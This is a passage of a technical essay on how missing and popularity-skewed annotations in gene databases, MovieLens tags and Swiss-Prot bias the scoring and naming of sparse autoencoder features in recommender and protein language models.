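**Popularity causes annotation.** Suppose the only arrow into annotation comes from popularity, which may also influence the concept and the activation. Among equally popular inputs, annotation is then unrelated to everything else, and the whole joint distribution is recoverable:

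P(A, C, Z) = P(C | A, Z, R) × P(A, Z)

The analyst estimates the first factor from annotated inputs and the second from all inputs, and can then calculate precision, recall or any other score. This requires some annotated inputs for every combination of activation and popularity. If staff have never checked any obscure products, the analyst can't estimate the first factor for them.

Missing annotations can sometimes be ignored even when the concept affects annotation indirectly. If sandals sell well and staff check whatever sells well, sandals are more likely to have annotations. *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026) calls this pattern mediated self-masking. It does no harm here if the analyst knows the sales, because the concept affects annotation only through sales.

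Complete-case analysis can also be valid in this graph, even though the data are not missing completely at random. It gives the correct overall precision if popularity is unrelated to the concept among active inputs, and the correct recall if popularity is unrelated to activation among inputs with the concept.

**The concept causes annotation.** Suppose instead that the only arrow into annotation comes from the concept. Mohan and Pearl compare this to a survey in which the very rich and the very poor withhold their incomes. If income is the only variable, no sample, however large, reveals its true distribution. For features, the graph alone doesn't make precision recoverable. Recall is recoverable simply by dropping the blanks, because activation is related to annotation only through the concept:

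P(A | C) = P(A | C, R)

Precision is sometimes recoverable too, with help from the data. The overall share of active inputs is a mixture of the shares among inputs with and without the concept:

P(A) = P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × (1 − P(C))

The analyst can estimate every other term in this equation and solve for P(C). In the earlier catalogue of 200 products, the feature is active on 15 of the 25 recorded sandals, on 5 of the 75 products recorded as something else, and on 30 products overall. So P(C) = (0.15 − 0.067)/(0.6 − 0.067) = 0.156, or about 31 sandals. The feature is active on 60% of them, about 19, which gives a precision of 0.625. Dropping the blanks gave 0.75, and counting them as negatives gave 0.5.

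Mohan and Pearl use the same calculation to recover the distribution of income from data on work experience. The calculation requires examples recorded as lacking the concept and a feature that responds to the concept, and it becomes very unstable if the response is weak. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of sandals and 8% of other products. Half the catalogue must be sandals if the feature is active on 9% of all products, but three quarters must be if it is active on 9.5%.

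**Both cause annotation.** When popularity and the concept both affect whether an input is annotated, dropping the blanks still gives the right recall among equally popular inputs. Overall recall is generally wrong because popular sandals are over-represented among the recorded ones, unless the feature has the same recall at every level of popularity. An analyst with recorded negatives can recover the rest by repeating the mixture calculation within each popularity group, although the estimates are noisier because each group has fewer inputs.

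These results for recall assume that activation and annotation have no common cause other than popularity, which is doubtful. Staff probably recognize a typical sandal more easily than an odd one, and a feature may also respond more strongly to typical sandals. Recall among recorded sandals would then be higher than recall among all sandals, and adjusting for popularity wouldn't correct this.

### Complete cases without complete randomness

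Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal (2023) explain in *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness* that a regression on complete cases is valid if, given the predictors, completeness is unrelated to the outcome. A predictor can even affect its own missingness, so many textbooks are wrong to require that data be missing completely at random. The paper illustrates this with a scatterplot in which the predictor is often missing when it is below zero. Deleting the incomplete cases thins out the left side of the plot, but the regression line stays where it was.

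Whether missing annotations can be ignored depends on which variable the analyst treats as the outcome. If annotation depends on popularity and the concept, an analyst can drop the unannotated examples and predict activation from those two variables. Predicting the concept from activation and popularity doesn't work, because the outcome then affects whether it is missing. Multiple imputation usually assumes that values are missing at random, so it can be biased even when the regression on annotated examples is valid.

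An analyst can occasionally make missingness ignorable by deleting more labels. Suppose staff record whether a product is waterproof mainly when it is a shoe, but some products have no label for whether they are shoes, and those shoe labels are missing at random given popularity. As Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal show, the analyst can then delete the "waterproof" label from every product without a shoe label. After the deletion, whether a product has a "waterproof" label depends on its shoe label only when that shoe label is recorded, so the missing labels are missing at random.

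For reasons like these, *Assumptions and analysis planning in studies with missing data in multiple variables* recommends asking whether the target quantity is recoverable, rather than only classifying the missingness by Rubin's types. Mohan and Pearl go further and question whether the classification is worth keeping, because anyone who can apply it must already have a model of what causes the missingness.

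### Databases that record only positives

In positive-unlabelled data, an input's label is always missing if the answer is "no". Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that all such data are missing not at random in Rubin's classification. The mixture calculation also fails, because there are no recorded negatives from which to estimate P(A | not C). The analyst has to make an assumption about which positives people record.

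Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, formalized the simplest one, "selected completely at random". Every true positive has the same chance c of having a record, whatever its other traits x:

P(R | C, x) = c, and therefore P(C | x) = P(R | x)/c

The factor c then scales every feature's recorded precision equally, so features scored against the same concept keep their correct order. Recall needs no adjustment. Comparisons between concepts remain unfair if c differs between them.

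Elkan and Noto applied their method to TCDB, a specialized database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. They drew a random sample of 4,906 Swiss-Prot protein records that were not in TCDB. A manual check found that 348 of them (7%) belonged there, so treating records missing from TCDB as negatives would have mislabelled these proteins.

A constant chance is often implausible. Bekker and colleagues note that automatically built knowledge bases draw on web text, which covers top professional sports teams much more fully than minor ones. They propose a weaker assumption, "selected at random", in which the chance can depend on observed traits:

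P(R | C, x) = e(x)

Here e(x) is the propensity score. If 800 obscure sandals have a propensity of 0.1 and 200 popular ones have a propensity of 0.9, the records will contain 80 obscure and 180 popular sandals. A feature that is active on every obscure sandal and no popular one has a true recall of 80%, but its recall among recorded sandals is 31%. A feature that is active on every popular sandal and no obscure one has a true recall of 20% and a measured recall of 69%. An analyst who assumed that every sandal was equally likely to be recorded would rank the two features in the wrong order. Knowing the propensities would let the analyst correct this by counting each recorded sandal as 1/e(x) sandals.

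The weaker assumption also covers the case of typical and odd sandals, if x includes whatever makes a sandal look typical. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes a special case in which people are less likely to label positives that resemble negatives, as with diseases that have few symptoms.

### Why the records can't reveal their own gaps

The propensity is rarely known, and analysts can't estimate it from positive-only records without further assumptions. Suppose every input with the concept has the same chance c of being recorded, and a feature's recorded precision is 30%. The feature could respond only to the concept, with c at 30%, or c could be 100% and 70% of the active inputs could lack the concept. A c below 30% is impossible, because the true precision is the recorded precision divided by c and can't exceed 100%. An analyst could estimate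 c from a group in which every input is known to have the concept. For example, if every product with "sandal" in its title is a sandal, the share of those products with a sandal record estimates c. But staff may find such products especially easy to label, in which case the chance isn't constant.

The ambiguity is worse if the chance varies with popularity. Suppose staff have recorded 4% of obscure products and 36% of popular products as sandals. Two very different catalogues would produce these figures:

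| | Obscure products | Popular products |
|---|---|---|
| **Uneven labelling:** true share of sandals | 40% | 40% |
| Coverage of sandals | 10% | 90% |
| Sandals among the blanks | 37.5% | 6.25% |
| **Uneven stock:** true share of sandals | 10% | 90% |
| Coverage of sandals | 40% | 40% |
| Sandals among the blanks | 6.25% | 84% |

In both catalogues, multiplying the true share by the coverage gives 4% and 36%. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) shows more generally, for medical data, that the likelihood contains only the product of the outcome probability and the propensity, so swapping the two models doesn't change the fit. We therefore can't tell from positive-only records whether popular products are more often sandals or just more often labelled.

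*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026), a study of diagnosis records, gives the share of positives among blank records as g(1 − c)/(c(1 − g)). Among people with given traits, g is the share recorded as positive and c is the coverage, or the share of positives that are recorded. The study could estimate coverage because it also had assay results for its participants, which a feature analyst normally lacks.

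Bekker and colleagues suggest assuming that the propensity depends on fewer traits than the concept does. For example, an analyst might assume that coverage depends on popularity but not on activation. Then c is constant within each popularity group, but the analyst still needs a way to find it for each group. Bekker and colleagues consider such an assumption trivially true if the labellers had no access to the omitted trait. This is too optimistic for features, because curators see the inputs even though they have no access to the activations, and both their choices and the activations may depend on how typical an input looks.

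Recorded negatives reduce the ambiguity without removing it. The catalogue of 200 products has both kinds of record, and each of the following assumptions reproduces all six of its counts exactly:

| | Coverage depends only on activation | Coverage depends only on the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sandals among the 10 active blanks | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Expected sandals among the 90 inactive blanks | 11.25 | 2.5 |
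| Precision | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Recall | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The labels are missing at random if coverage depends only on activation, and missing not at random if it depends only on the concept. More products would make the six counts more precise but wouldn't help us choose between these assumptions.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) prove in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that any model in which values are missing not at random can be replaced by one in which they are missing at random, with the same fit to the data. Any fitted model can be split into a part that describes the recorded values and the pattern of gaps, and a part that describes the missing values given the rest. Only the first part has to match the data, so an analyst can replace the second with a version in which values are missing at random, which changes the predictions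 for the missing values. A statistical test can still favour one type of missingness within a chosen family of models, but the result depends on that family being right.

Mohan and Pearl nevertheless show that missingness at random is sometimes testable. This is compatible with the earlier result because they use a stricter definition. Under Rubin's definition, missingness can depend on any value that happens to be recorded for an input, while under theirs it can depend only on variables recorded for every input. The stricter definition has testable consequences if at least two variables have gaps. Suppose both "sandal" and "leather" have gaps. Among products annotated for "sandal" that have the same popularity and activation, the share of sandals should be the same whether or not a product also has a leather annotation. If the shares are 40% and 20%, the labels are not missing at random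 in this stricter sense.

Equal shares would not prove the opposite. The test cannot be run with only one incomplete concept. In a positives-only database, the comparison is uninformative even with thousands of concepts, because every product annotated for "sandal" is a sandal.

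## Why do popular and well-studied items have more annotations?

An analyst can't tell from the records alone how coverage varies across inputs, so correcting for that variation requires knowing how people produced the records. In both gene databases and film catalogues, people mostly annotate items that already get attention.

Popular items can collect more annotations even if nobody favours them. Suppose every viewer of a heist film has a 1 in 1,000 chance of tagging it "heist". A film with 20 viewers then has a 2% chance of getting the tag, while one with 50,000 viewers is practically certain to get it, about 50 times on average. In practice the gap is often wider, because existing annotations influence what people study or tag next.

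### How gene annotations accumulate

Curators often add a gene to the Gene Ontology on the basis of a published experiment. They read the paper, choose terms that match its findings and add a code for the type of evidence (Schnoes, Ream and colleagues, 2013, *Biases in the Experimental Annotations of Protein Function*). They can't annotate a gene this way if nobody has published on it.

Whether a gene gets studied depends partly on whether it already has annotations. *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* (Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri, 2018) describes the cycle. A typical experiment returns a list of hundreds or thousands of genes that behave differently in, say, patients and healthy people. Researchers look for functions that are unusually common in the list, and choose genes with those functions for further work. That work produces more papers, and so more annotations, for the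 same genes. Genes without annotations aren't chosen this way because they can't match any function.

Laboratory tools also limit what curators can record. Schnoes and colleagues give the example of RNA interference, a technique for silencing genes. The RNA doesn't cross the blood-brain barrier, so these experiments provide no data on the central nervous system, and a gene's importance in neurons could go unrecorded.

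Computed annotations fill many of the gaps. By January 2015, automated methods had assigned 57% of human gene annotations, according to *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues, 2018). One method copies annotations between species, assuming that corresponding genes do similar things. Maertens and colleagues consider this assumption often safe, but warn that it can overemphasize processes that many species share. The method also does little for genes that exist only in primates, which have no counterparts in flies or yeast and are already more common among poorly studied genes.

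Copying annotations to fill gaps also adds errors, so it can replace one bias with another. Maertens and colleagues cite estimated error rates of 49% for annotations inferred from sequence similarity and 13% to 18% for curated annotations in one database.

### How unequal gene annotations are

Haynes and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every gene has the same number of annotations and approaches 1 if a single gene has nearly all of them. Four genes with 1, 1, 1 and 7 annotations have a Gini coefficient of 0.45. For human genes in the Gene Ontology, the coefficient rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017, while the number of annotations grew from 32,259 to 185,276. Seven other measures of inequality also rose.

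Haynes and colleagues simulated several ways of distributing new annotations, starting from the database's first release, to find out what kind of growth could have made annotation more unequal. Inequality would have stayed the same if each gene had gained annotations in proportion to its initial share. The actual rise in inequality most closely matched models in which genes that began with many annotations received more than their proportional share.

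However, the Gini coefficient was calculated only for genes with at least one annotation, and their number rose from 9,664 in 2001 to 17,314 in 2017. If G is that coefficient and s is the share of all genes that have an annotation, including the unannotated genes changes the coefficient to 1 − s(1 − G). Taking the 20,698 protein-coding genes on Haynes and colleagues' list as the total for both years gives roughly 0.65 for 2001 and 0.56 for 2017. Annotations therefore became more evenly spread across all protein-coding genes, although they became less even among annotated genes.

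The growing number of annotated genes also makes the "rich get richer" explanation less certain. If thousands of genes each gained a first annotation or two, the Gini coefficient among annotated genes would rise even if the counts for previously annotated genes had all grown by the same proportion. Still, an analyst who drops unannotated genes is left with the group in which inequality has grown.

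Coverage is also uneven in other biological databases. The Gini coefficient was 0.33 for Reactome, a database of biological pathways, 0.68 for recorded protein structures and 0.82 for publications linking genes to diseases. Among 12 other organisms in the Gene Ontology, inequality rose over time in some and fell in others.

Tomczak and colleagues describe the same imbalance in human protein-coding genes. In 2015, 16% of these genes had more than 10 annotations each and together held 58% of all annotations. Another 49% had between 1 and 10, and about a third had none. The imbalance doesn't depend on the arbitrary cutoff of 10, since the 9.2% of genes with at least 15 annotations held 44% of the total. These figures exclude automated annotations. With those included, 27% of genes held 69% of annotations.

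The number of genes without annotations depends heavily on what counts as an annotation. In *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era*, Ryan, Sahay and colleagues (2025) found that only 611 protein-coding genes, about 3%, had no annotations in data from October 2024. But they included automated annotations, while Tomczak and colleagues excluded both these and records of where in the cell a gene's product is found. The fall from a third to 3% therefore doesn't measure progress over nine years.

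Even annotated genes can be poorly covered. In Ryan and colleagues' data, the gene *transforming growth factor beta 1* had more than 1,000 terms, while *chromosome 6 open reading frame 62* had two. Tomczak and colleagues found that extensively studied genes have both more terms and more specific ones. An analyst naming a feature that is active on little-studied genes may therefore have only broad concepts to choose from, even if the feature tracks something narrow.

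Proteins that receive more research attention also tend to have more recorded interactions. Şenbabaoğlu, Sümer and colleagues (2016), in *A Multi-Method Approach for Proteomic Network Inference in 11 Human Cancers*, cite a correlation of 0.77 between the number of publications that mention a protein and the number of interactions curators have recorded for it. They warn that this makes such a database an imperfect standard for judging computational methods. Feature studies also use annotations as a standard.

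### What large experiments record

High-throughput experiments, which test many proteins at once, might seem likely to even out coverage. They do reach many proteins that smaller studies miss, but they record only certain kinds of information. Schnoes and colleagues examined 76,137 articles that had supplied experimental annotations:

| Proteins annotated per article | Share of articles | Share of annotated proteins |
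|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.09% | 16.56% |
| 2–9 | 42.32% | 37.11% |
| 10–99 | 3.51% | 21.19% |
| 100 or more | 0.14% | 25.13% |

Only 5% of the terms from the 108 articles in the last row describe a protein's molecular function, such as the reaction it speeds up, while 57% describe where in the cell it is. In the three other groups, 22% to 26% of terms describe molecular function and 17% to 25% describe location. Schnoes and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of high-throughput tests for molecular function.

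Many proteins have experimental annotations only from high-throughput studies. This was true of 35% of the 11,521 human proteins with experimental annotations, compared with 62% in fission yeast and 12% in mice. These large studies also overlap. Twelve of them on the roundworm *C. elegans* annotated 8,416 proteins in total, but these included only 3,338 different sequences.

Differences in coverage affect which concept an analyst chooses to name a feature. Suppose all of a feature's active proteins have a certain molecular function, but coverage among them is 5% for that function and 60% for a location. If missing annotations count as negatives and concepts are scored by precision, the location scores higher as long as more than one in twelve active proteins has it. Adjusting for how well studied each protein is won't solve this, because the two concepts have different coverage on the same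 proteins.

### Does the imbalance reflect real importance?

Some of the difference in annotation counts probably reflects real differences in how many functions genes have. A gene with more functions should have more annotations even if coverage is the same for every gene. Annotation counts alone can't show how much of the difference comes from genes having more functions and how much comes from a larger share of their functions being recorded.

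Changes over time can help separate the effect of research from that of biology, because human biology stays much the same while the records grow. Tomczak and colleagues tracked the term "response to interferon-gamma", part of the body's defence against viruses. Biologists had known since 1981 that influenza triggers this defence, but the term didn't exist in the Gene Ontology until 2008, and only 15 human genes had it up to 2011. In 2012 the number jumped to 87. The number of papers on influenza had roughly doubled between 2008 and 2010, around the time of the H1N1 pandemic. Tomczak and colleagues think this research probably took about two years to reach the database. The genes had these functions all along, so the increase must be due to better coverage, whatever prompted it.

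Maertens and colleagues looked for evidence that cancer researchers study the most important genes. Among 6,744 genes whose activity is associated with worse outcomes in cancer patients, they found that 4,537, about two thirds, had fewer than 50 publications. In separate data on brain, colon and prostate cancer, they compared the number of publications on a gene with two rough indicators of its importance: how strongly its activity is linked to that of other genes, and how closely it is associated with the severity of the disease. Neither was consistently related to the number of publications.

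Haynes and colleagues found a similar result in data from 104 conditions and more than 41,000 patients. Among gene–disease pairs with at least ten publications, the number of publications did not correlate with the strength of evidence that the gene's activity changes in the disease (−0.003), but it correlated weakly with the gene's number of annotations (0.11).

These tests are weaker evidence of misplaced attention than they may seem. A gene can cause a disease through a mutation without its activity changing much, and Haynes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had other good reasons to study famous cases such as *BRCA1* in breast cancer. They also found no significant correlation in a separate comparison with genetic associations, which partly answers this objection. But leaving out pairs with few publications narrows the range of publication counts in the data, which could hide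 a relationship that exists across all genes.

There is also some evidence that researchers focus on genes that are more important biologically. In the data from Maertens and colleagues, almost 30% of the well-studied genes were linked to an inherited single-gene disease, compared with 10% of the others. Well-studied genes were also more likely to be shared across distant species. But both traits make a gene easier to study. A single-gene disease has a clear cause to look for, and researchers can experiment on a shared gene in yeast or mice.

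Neglected genes can turn out to matter. Haynes and colleagues give the example of *PTK7*, which had no well-established role when their group linked it to lung cancer. Other researchers soon developed a drug that targets it, and the drug caused sustained tumour regression in a preclinical study.

The tumour-suppressor gene *TP53* has more than 7,700 publications and may well deserve them. Whether it does makes little difference for explaining features, because genes that researchers chose for their importance are an unrepresentative sample of the genes that activate a feature.

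The gaps also cluster by function. Maertens and colleagues grouped genes whose activity rises and falls together in prostate cancer. In the group associated with processing messenger RNA, 81% of genes were poorly studied, compared with 34% in the group associated with the cell cycle. If a feature were equally active on both groups, an analyst using the recorded functions would probably see mostly cell-cycle functions.

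One group of 60 genes in the brain-cancer data had no more recorded protein interactions than expected by chance, so it could easily have been mistaken for noise. A separate prediction method linked 24 of the genes to myelination (the insulation of nerve fibres), which has only 33 known human genes. Maertens and colleagues conclude that the group probably reflects real but undocumented biology. The link is predicted rather than shown by experiment, but it suggests that neural features without a matching concept shouldn't be dismissed as noise either.

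### User tags and knowledge bases

Encyclopaedic databases have similar gaps. Bekker and colleagues give the example of web text, which covers top sports teams better than minor ones. This suggests that fame affects coverage, but a database's own rules can affect it as much.

Zhu (2022) notes in *Identifying Films with Noir Characteristics Using Audience's Tags on MovieLens* that the film database IMDb applies the label "film noir" only to films from 1927 to 1958. A later film in the same style doesn't get the label, however famous it is. IMDb also lists at most three genres per film. Some films from the permitted years lack the label too, such as *Leave Her to Heaven*, which film scholars often consider noir. Zhu therefore treated the 453 labelled films in the dataset as known positives and every other film as unlabelled.

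Music annotations also have large gaps. *Mixtape Application* (2016) found that 47% of songs in data from Last.fm, a music service where listeners can tag songs, had at least one tag. Among songs that also had an identifier from MusicBrainz, a separate music database, the figure was 75%. Popularity could plausibly explain why songs that appear in one database are more likely to be described in another, but this comparison doesn't test that.

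The design of a tagging system can add to the imbalance. According to *The Wisdom of the Few?* (2015), Last.fm shows users an item's five most popular tags when they tag it. This encourages them to repeat those tags. Last.fm had 11 tag assignments per tagged item, compared with 4 on Flickr, where people tagged only their own photographs. Some of the extra assignments are repeats, which raise an item's tag count without recording any new concept.

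### How many MovieLens films have tags?

MovieLens is a film recommendation service whose users can rate films and describe them with short tags of their own. GroupLens (2019), the research group that runs it, released a dataset with 25 million ratings and 1,093,360 tag applications for 62,423 films. The tags record only which descriptions apply to a film, not which ones don't.

Zhu counts only 14,592 of the dataset's 162,541 users (9%) who added tags. Of the 51,402 narrative films Zhu examined, 38,366 (75%) had at least one tag. Coverage for any particular concept must be lower, because a film tagged only "funny" has no record of whether it involves a heist.

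The 75% is an average over all these films, and neither Zhu nor GroupLens breaks it down by popularity. *Latent Geometry of Taste* (2026) found that a small group of blockbusters received most of the ratings in a newer and larger MovieLens release, while most films had few. If people tag the films they watch, coverage should follow a similar pattern, but this is an inference from the ratings. Analysts could check it directly, since the ratings and tags share film identifiers.

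The dataset also includes scores that GroupLens computed from tags, ratings and written reviews. They measure how strongly a film has each of 1,129 properties, such as "atmospheric". Every film included has a score for every property, but GroupLens' *MovieLens 25M Dataset* (2019) lists 15 million scores, so only about 13,000 films, or roughly a fifth of the total, are included. The method has little data for films with few tags, ratings or reviews, so it probably helps least with the films that have the fewest annotations.

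More tagging won't necessarily close the gap between popular films and others. The dataset GroupLens generated in October 2023 has 2,000,072 tag applications for 87,585 films, an average of 22.8 per film, up from 17.5. But if the new tags went mainly to popular films, many others could still have none.

### Naming features with MovieLens tags

Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, used these tags to name features in film recommendation models. They trained models to predict which films a user would like, counting a rating of at least 4 out of 5 as a like. This left 40,857 films and 160,776 users. They then trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 features, at most 16 of them active at once, on the models' internal descriptions of users. Neither kind of training used the tags.

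To name the features, they passed each film through the model as if it were the only film a user had liked, and recorded how strongly every feature responded. They combined these activations with the tags:

Mₜⱼ = Σᵢ p(t, i) zᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of feature j on film i, and p(t, i) is the share of all tag applications in which users gave film i the tag t. Finally, they applied TF-IDF, a weighting from text search that favours distinctive pairings over common ones, and matched features with their highest-scoring tags.

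A film without tags has p(t, i) = 0 for every tag, so it has no effect on any name, however strongly it activates a feature. For the other films, p(t, i) can be split into two factors:

p(t, i) = p(i) × p(t | i)

The first factor is the film's share of all tag applications, and the second is the share of the film's tags that are t. The method therefore drops untagged films and weights the rest by how often people tagged them.

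Weighting tags by how often they were applied can bias an explanation more than missing tags do. Suppose a feature responds equally to 100 little-known heist films and one blockbuster set in space. Half of the heist films have no tags, and the other 50 have each been tagged "heist" once. The blockbuster has been tagged "space adventure" 200 times. Before TF-IDF, "space adventure" scores 200 and "heist" scores 50, although "space adventure" describes only one of the 101 films. If each film counted at most once per tag, "heist" would score 50 and "space adventure" would score 1, even with half the heist films untagged.

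The invented films at the start of this section show why tag counts exaggerate popularity. The film with 50,000 viewers was about 50 times as likely as the film with 20 viewers to have a "heist" tag, but its expected number of "heist" tags was 2,500 times as high. Recording only whether a film has the tag would remove much of this difference.

TF-IDF doesn't reliably correct for popular items having more annotations. Spišák and colleagues used it in two ways. The first gives more weight to tags associated with few features. A film activates at most 16 features, so a tag that users apply mainly to one blockbuster can look very distinctive. The second gives more weight to features associated with few tags, which doesn't change how much each film contributes to a tag.

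In the real data, the first *Star Wars* film resembles the invented blockbuster. It accounts for more than 0.6% of all tag applications, roughly 250 times what it would have if they were spread equally across the films in the study. One feature was the best match for three tags, "space action", "space adventure" and "classic sci-fi". Spišák and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a combination of vague concepts and item popularity bias, because *Star Wars* has all three tags, which makes them hard to tell apart.

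### Removing rare tags

Spišák and colleagues also removed every tag that users had applied fewer than 100 times, to reduce noise. Many rare tags are noise. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (2022) used an older MovieLens dataset, filtered to films that the tagger had rated highly, and found that 11,145 of the 20,068 tags had each been applied by only one user. Some were private notes, such as "on dvr", which one person had applied to 210 films.

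But the cutoff counts how many times users applied a tag, not how many films they applied it to. It keeps a tag that users applied 100 times to the same hit film and removes one that they applied once to each of 99 obscure films. Only 268 tags in the older dataset were applied to at least 50 different films, so a concept can easily have too few records to pass the cutoff. Zhu instead kept tags that more than 10 users had applied and that appeared on more than 10 films. This rule also removes private notes, but a tag can't stay in the vocabulary because of a single popular film.

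### How far to trust the names

Spišák and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the features match real concepts. The first is that many tags were associated with an unusual, narrow set of features. "James Bond" and "Quentin Tarantino" were among the most selective tags, and "boring" was among the least. This ranking is plausible, but a tag that users apply to only a few films will look selective whether or not any feature tracks the concept, because those films can activate only a few of the 8,192 features.

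The second kind of evidence comes from changing the recommendations. When Spišák and colleagues strengthened a feature matched with "love story" for one user, the list shifted towards *Titanic*, *The Sound of Music* and *Casablanca*. This is more convincing because it shows what the feature does in the model. But their larger test used the tags to decide which recommendations were on target, so an obscure love story that nobody had tagged would count as a miss.

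How badly uneven tagging distorts feature names also depends on whether the features respond to popularity. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, found such features in a different recommendation model. They created two groups of artificial users by replacing every item in real users' histories with random popular items for one group and random unpopular items for the other, then compared how strongly each feature responded to the two groups. Switching off the features that most favoured popular items spread the recommendations more evenly, and switching off those that most favoured unpopular items had the opposite effect.

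Ahmadov and Mansoury didn't use tags, and their result may not apply to the models that Spišák and colleagues studied. If it does, the features that respond mainly to unpopular films have the least reliable names, because those films probably have the fewest tags.

Spišák and colleagues blame popularity for one blurred feature, but they did not measure the bias from missing or uneven tags. They don't report how many of a typical feature's active films have no tags, or how many names would change if every tagged film had equal weight. The method clearly favours heavily tagged films, but we don't know how many names are wrong as a result.

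## How do missing labels affect the explanation of protein-model features?

Researchers can check the effect of missing labels more directly in protein models than in film recommenders. A protein's sequence gives the amino acid at every position, and a program can use the protein's structure to compute which parts are helices, so they can score the same model against both complete and incomplete labels and see how much the results change.

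### How InterPLM scores a feature

Simon and Zou trained InterPLM's autoencoders on 5 million randomly chosen sequences from UniRef50, a broad collection also used to train ESM-2. They scored the features on 50,000 reviewed proteins from Swiss-Prot. Unreviewed proteins can therefore influence what a feature detects without being used to name it.

Simon and Zou also divide each feature's activations by its highest value on the 50,000 reviewed proteins. Suppose a feature reaches 10 on some unreviewed family but never more than 2 on reviewed proteins. An activation of 1.2 then counts as 0.6 of the maximum, and the feature gets its name from proteins that barely activate it.

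Next, they converted the Swiss-Prot entries into yes-or-no labels for each residue (amino acid) and split the proteins into two halves. They kept a concept only if the first half contained more than 10 labelled domains or more than 1,500 labelled residues, which left 433 concepts. The filter avoids scores based on a handful of examples, but it counts only the cases that curators have recorded. If a domain of 100 residues occurs 40 times in the first half and curators have recorded a quarter of the copies, it has 10 labelled domains and 1,000 labelled residues. It fails both tests, so no feature can be matched to it.

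For the remaining concepts, Simon and Zou combine the recall by domain described earlier with precision by residue. A feature's precision therefore falls if it activates in an unrecorded domain, but its recall doesn't fall if it fails to activate there.

This combination can reverse the order of two features. Suppose the proteins contain 40 copies of a domain, and curators have recorded 30 of them. One feature is active on two residues in every copy. Another is active on two residues in each recorded copy but inactive on the other 10, perhaps because those copies come from little-studied species and look different.

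| | True precision | True recall | True F1 | Recorded precision | Recorded recall | Recorded F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on all 40 copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Active on the 30 recorded copies | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two features exactly swap scores because unrecorded copies count as errors when the perfect detector finds them, but not when the other feature misses them.

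Labels also influence which features exist to be explained. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders per layer with different settings. For each one they found the best F1 for every concept, averaged these scores, and kept the autoencoder with the highest average. They used only the 135 concepts with enough records in a fifth of the first half, so separating poorly annotated concepts unusually well would not have raised an autoencoder's score. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) use annotations during the training of their autoencoder, ProtSAE. Gaps in the records could then affect the features themselves, although this is an inference they did not measure directly.

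### How many features get a label

In the best layer, 2,548 of 10,240 features (about 25%) passed the F1 cutoff, but across layers the share was below 20%. A larger vocabulary of concepts doesn't necessarily raise this share much. *RumiFold* (2026) uses 100,000 proteins to compare features with 562 concepts for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins. For an autoencoder trained on ESM-C, a newer protein language model, 21.3% of the features that ever activate got a label. The models and labelling rules differ, so the results of the two studies aren't strictly comparable.

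Many of the unexplained features are probably not noise. Simon and Zou asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, to describe 1,200 features from examples of proteins that activated them to different degrees. Claude then used each description to predict the feature's highest activation on other proteins. The median correlation between the predicted and true values was 0.72, and a feature's Swiss-Prot score was only weakly correlated (0.11) with how well its description predicted activation. If features without a good Swiss-Prot match were mostly noise, their descriptions should have produced much less accurate predictions.

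This evidence is limited because the test left out features with too few strongly activating proteins and used only proteins from Swiss-Prot. Claude also had the proteins' database records when it wrote the descriptions and when it made the predictions. A description could therefore work well on reviewed proteins but fail on unreviewed ones.

### False positives that are missing labels

Some apparent errors are gaps in the database, as with the Nudix motif described earlier. Simon and Zou found a similar case with peptidase S1, a domain in protein-cutting enzymes. The feature activates across an 80-residue span, and other databases list the domain in a protein that Swiss-Prot doesn't label with it. In both cases, InterPro confirms that the protein contains the motif or domain somewhere, which is slightly weaker evidence than confirming it at the position where the feature is active.

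Another feature activates next to sites where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound. Most of the proteins that activate it have no labelled binding site, only a text description suggesting this activity. Simon and Zou used one well-labelled protein to propose sites in the others, but they say these proposals need further validation.

Other false positives are genuine. Three features in one group share the label "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", a barrel-shaped structure in bacterial membranes. One fits the label almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two score 0.793 and 0.611 because they also activate on other kinds of beta barrel. Their label is too narrow, but missing annotations could have produced the same scores.

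The Nudix and peptidase cases do not show how often a false positive is really a missing label, because Simon and Zou looked among features that already matched a concept well, where an unlabelled protein is most likely to be an omission. If a set of features had 10,000 false positives and three were found to be missing labels, the true number of missing labels could be anywhere from three to nearly 10,000. Estimating the rate requires checking all the false positives, or a random sample of them, with a method that can show that the concept is absent as well as present.

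A second database often can't provide that check, because it may have the same gap. Lindsey, in *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself*, searched for matches to about 600 unannotated proteins from viruses that infect bacteria. Nearly all (94%) had a near-identical match, but 82% of the matches were also "uncharacterized" or "hypothetical". Only about 10% had a specific function that could fill the gap. Counting a false positive as a missing label only when another database confirms it would therefore overlook many missing labels.

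Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, automated the search for missing labels. They matched features against more than 20 annotation sources and compared the three-dimensional structures of the regions that activate each feature. If a protein has the same recognizable structure as the labelled ones but no label, the pipeline flags it. They found at least 491 missing topology annotations in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by structure. (The topology level groups domains by their overall shape and the way their parts connect.)

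This shows that the Nudix case wasn't a rare accident, but 491 is only a count. Calculating a rate would require the total number of unlabelled proteins that activate the same features and the share of them that have the structure.

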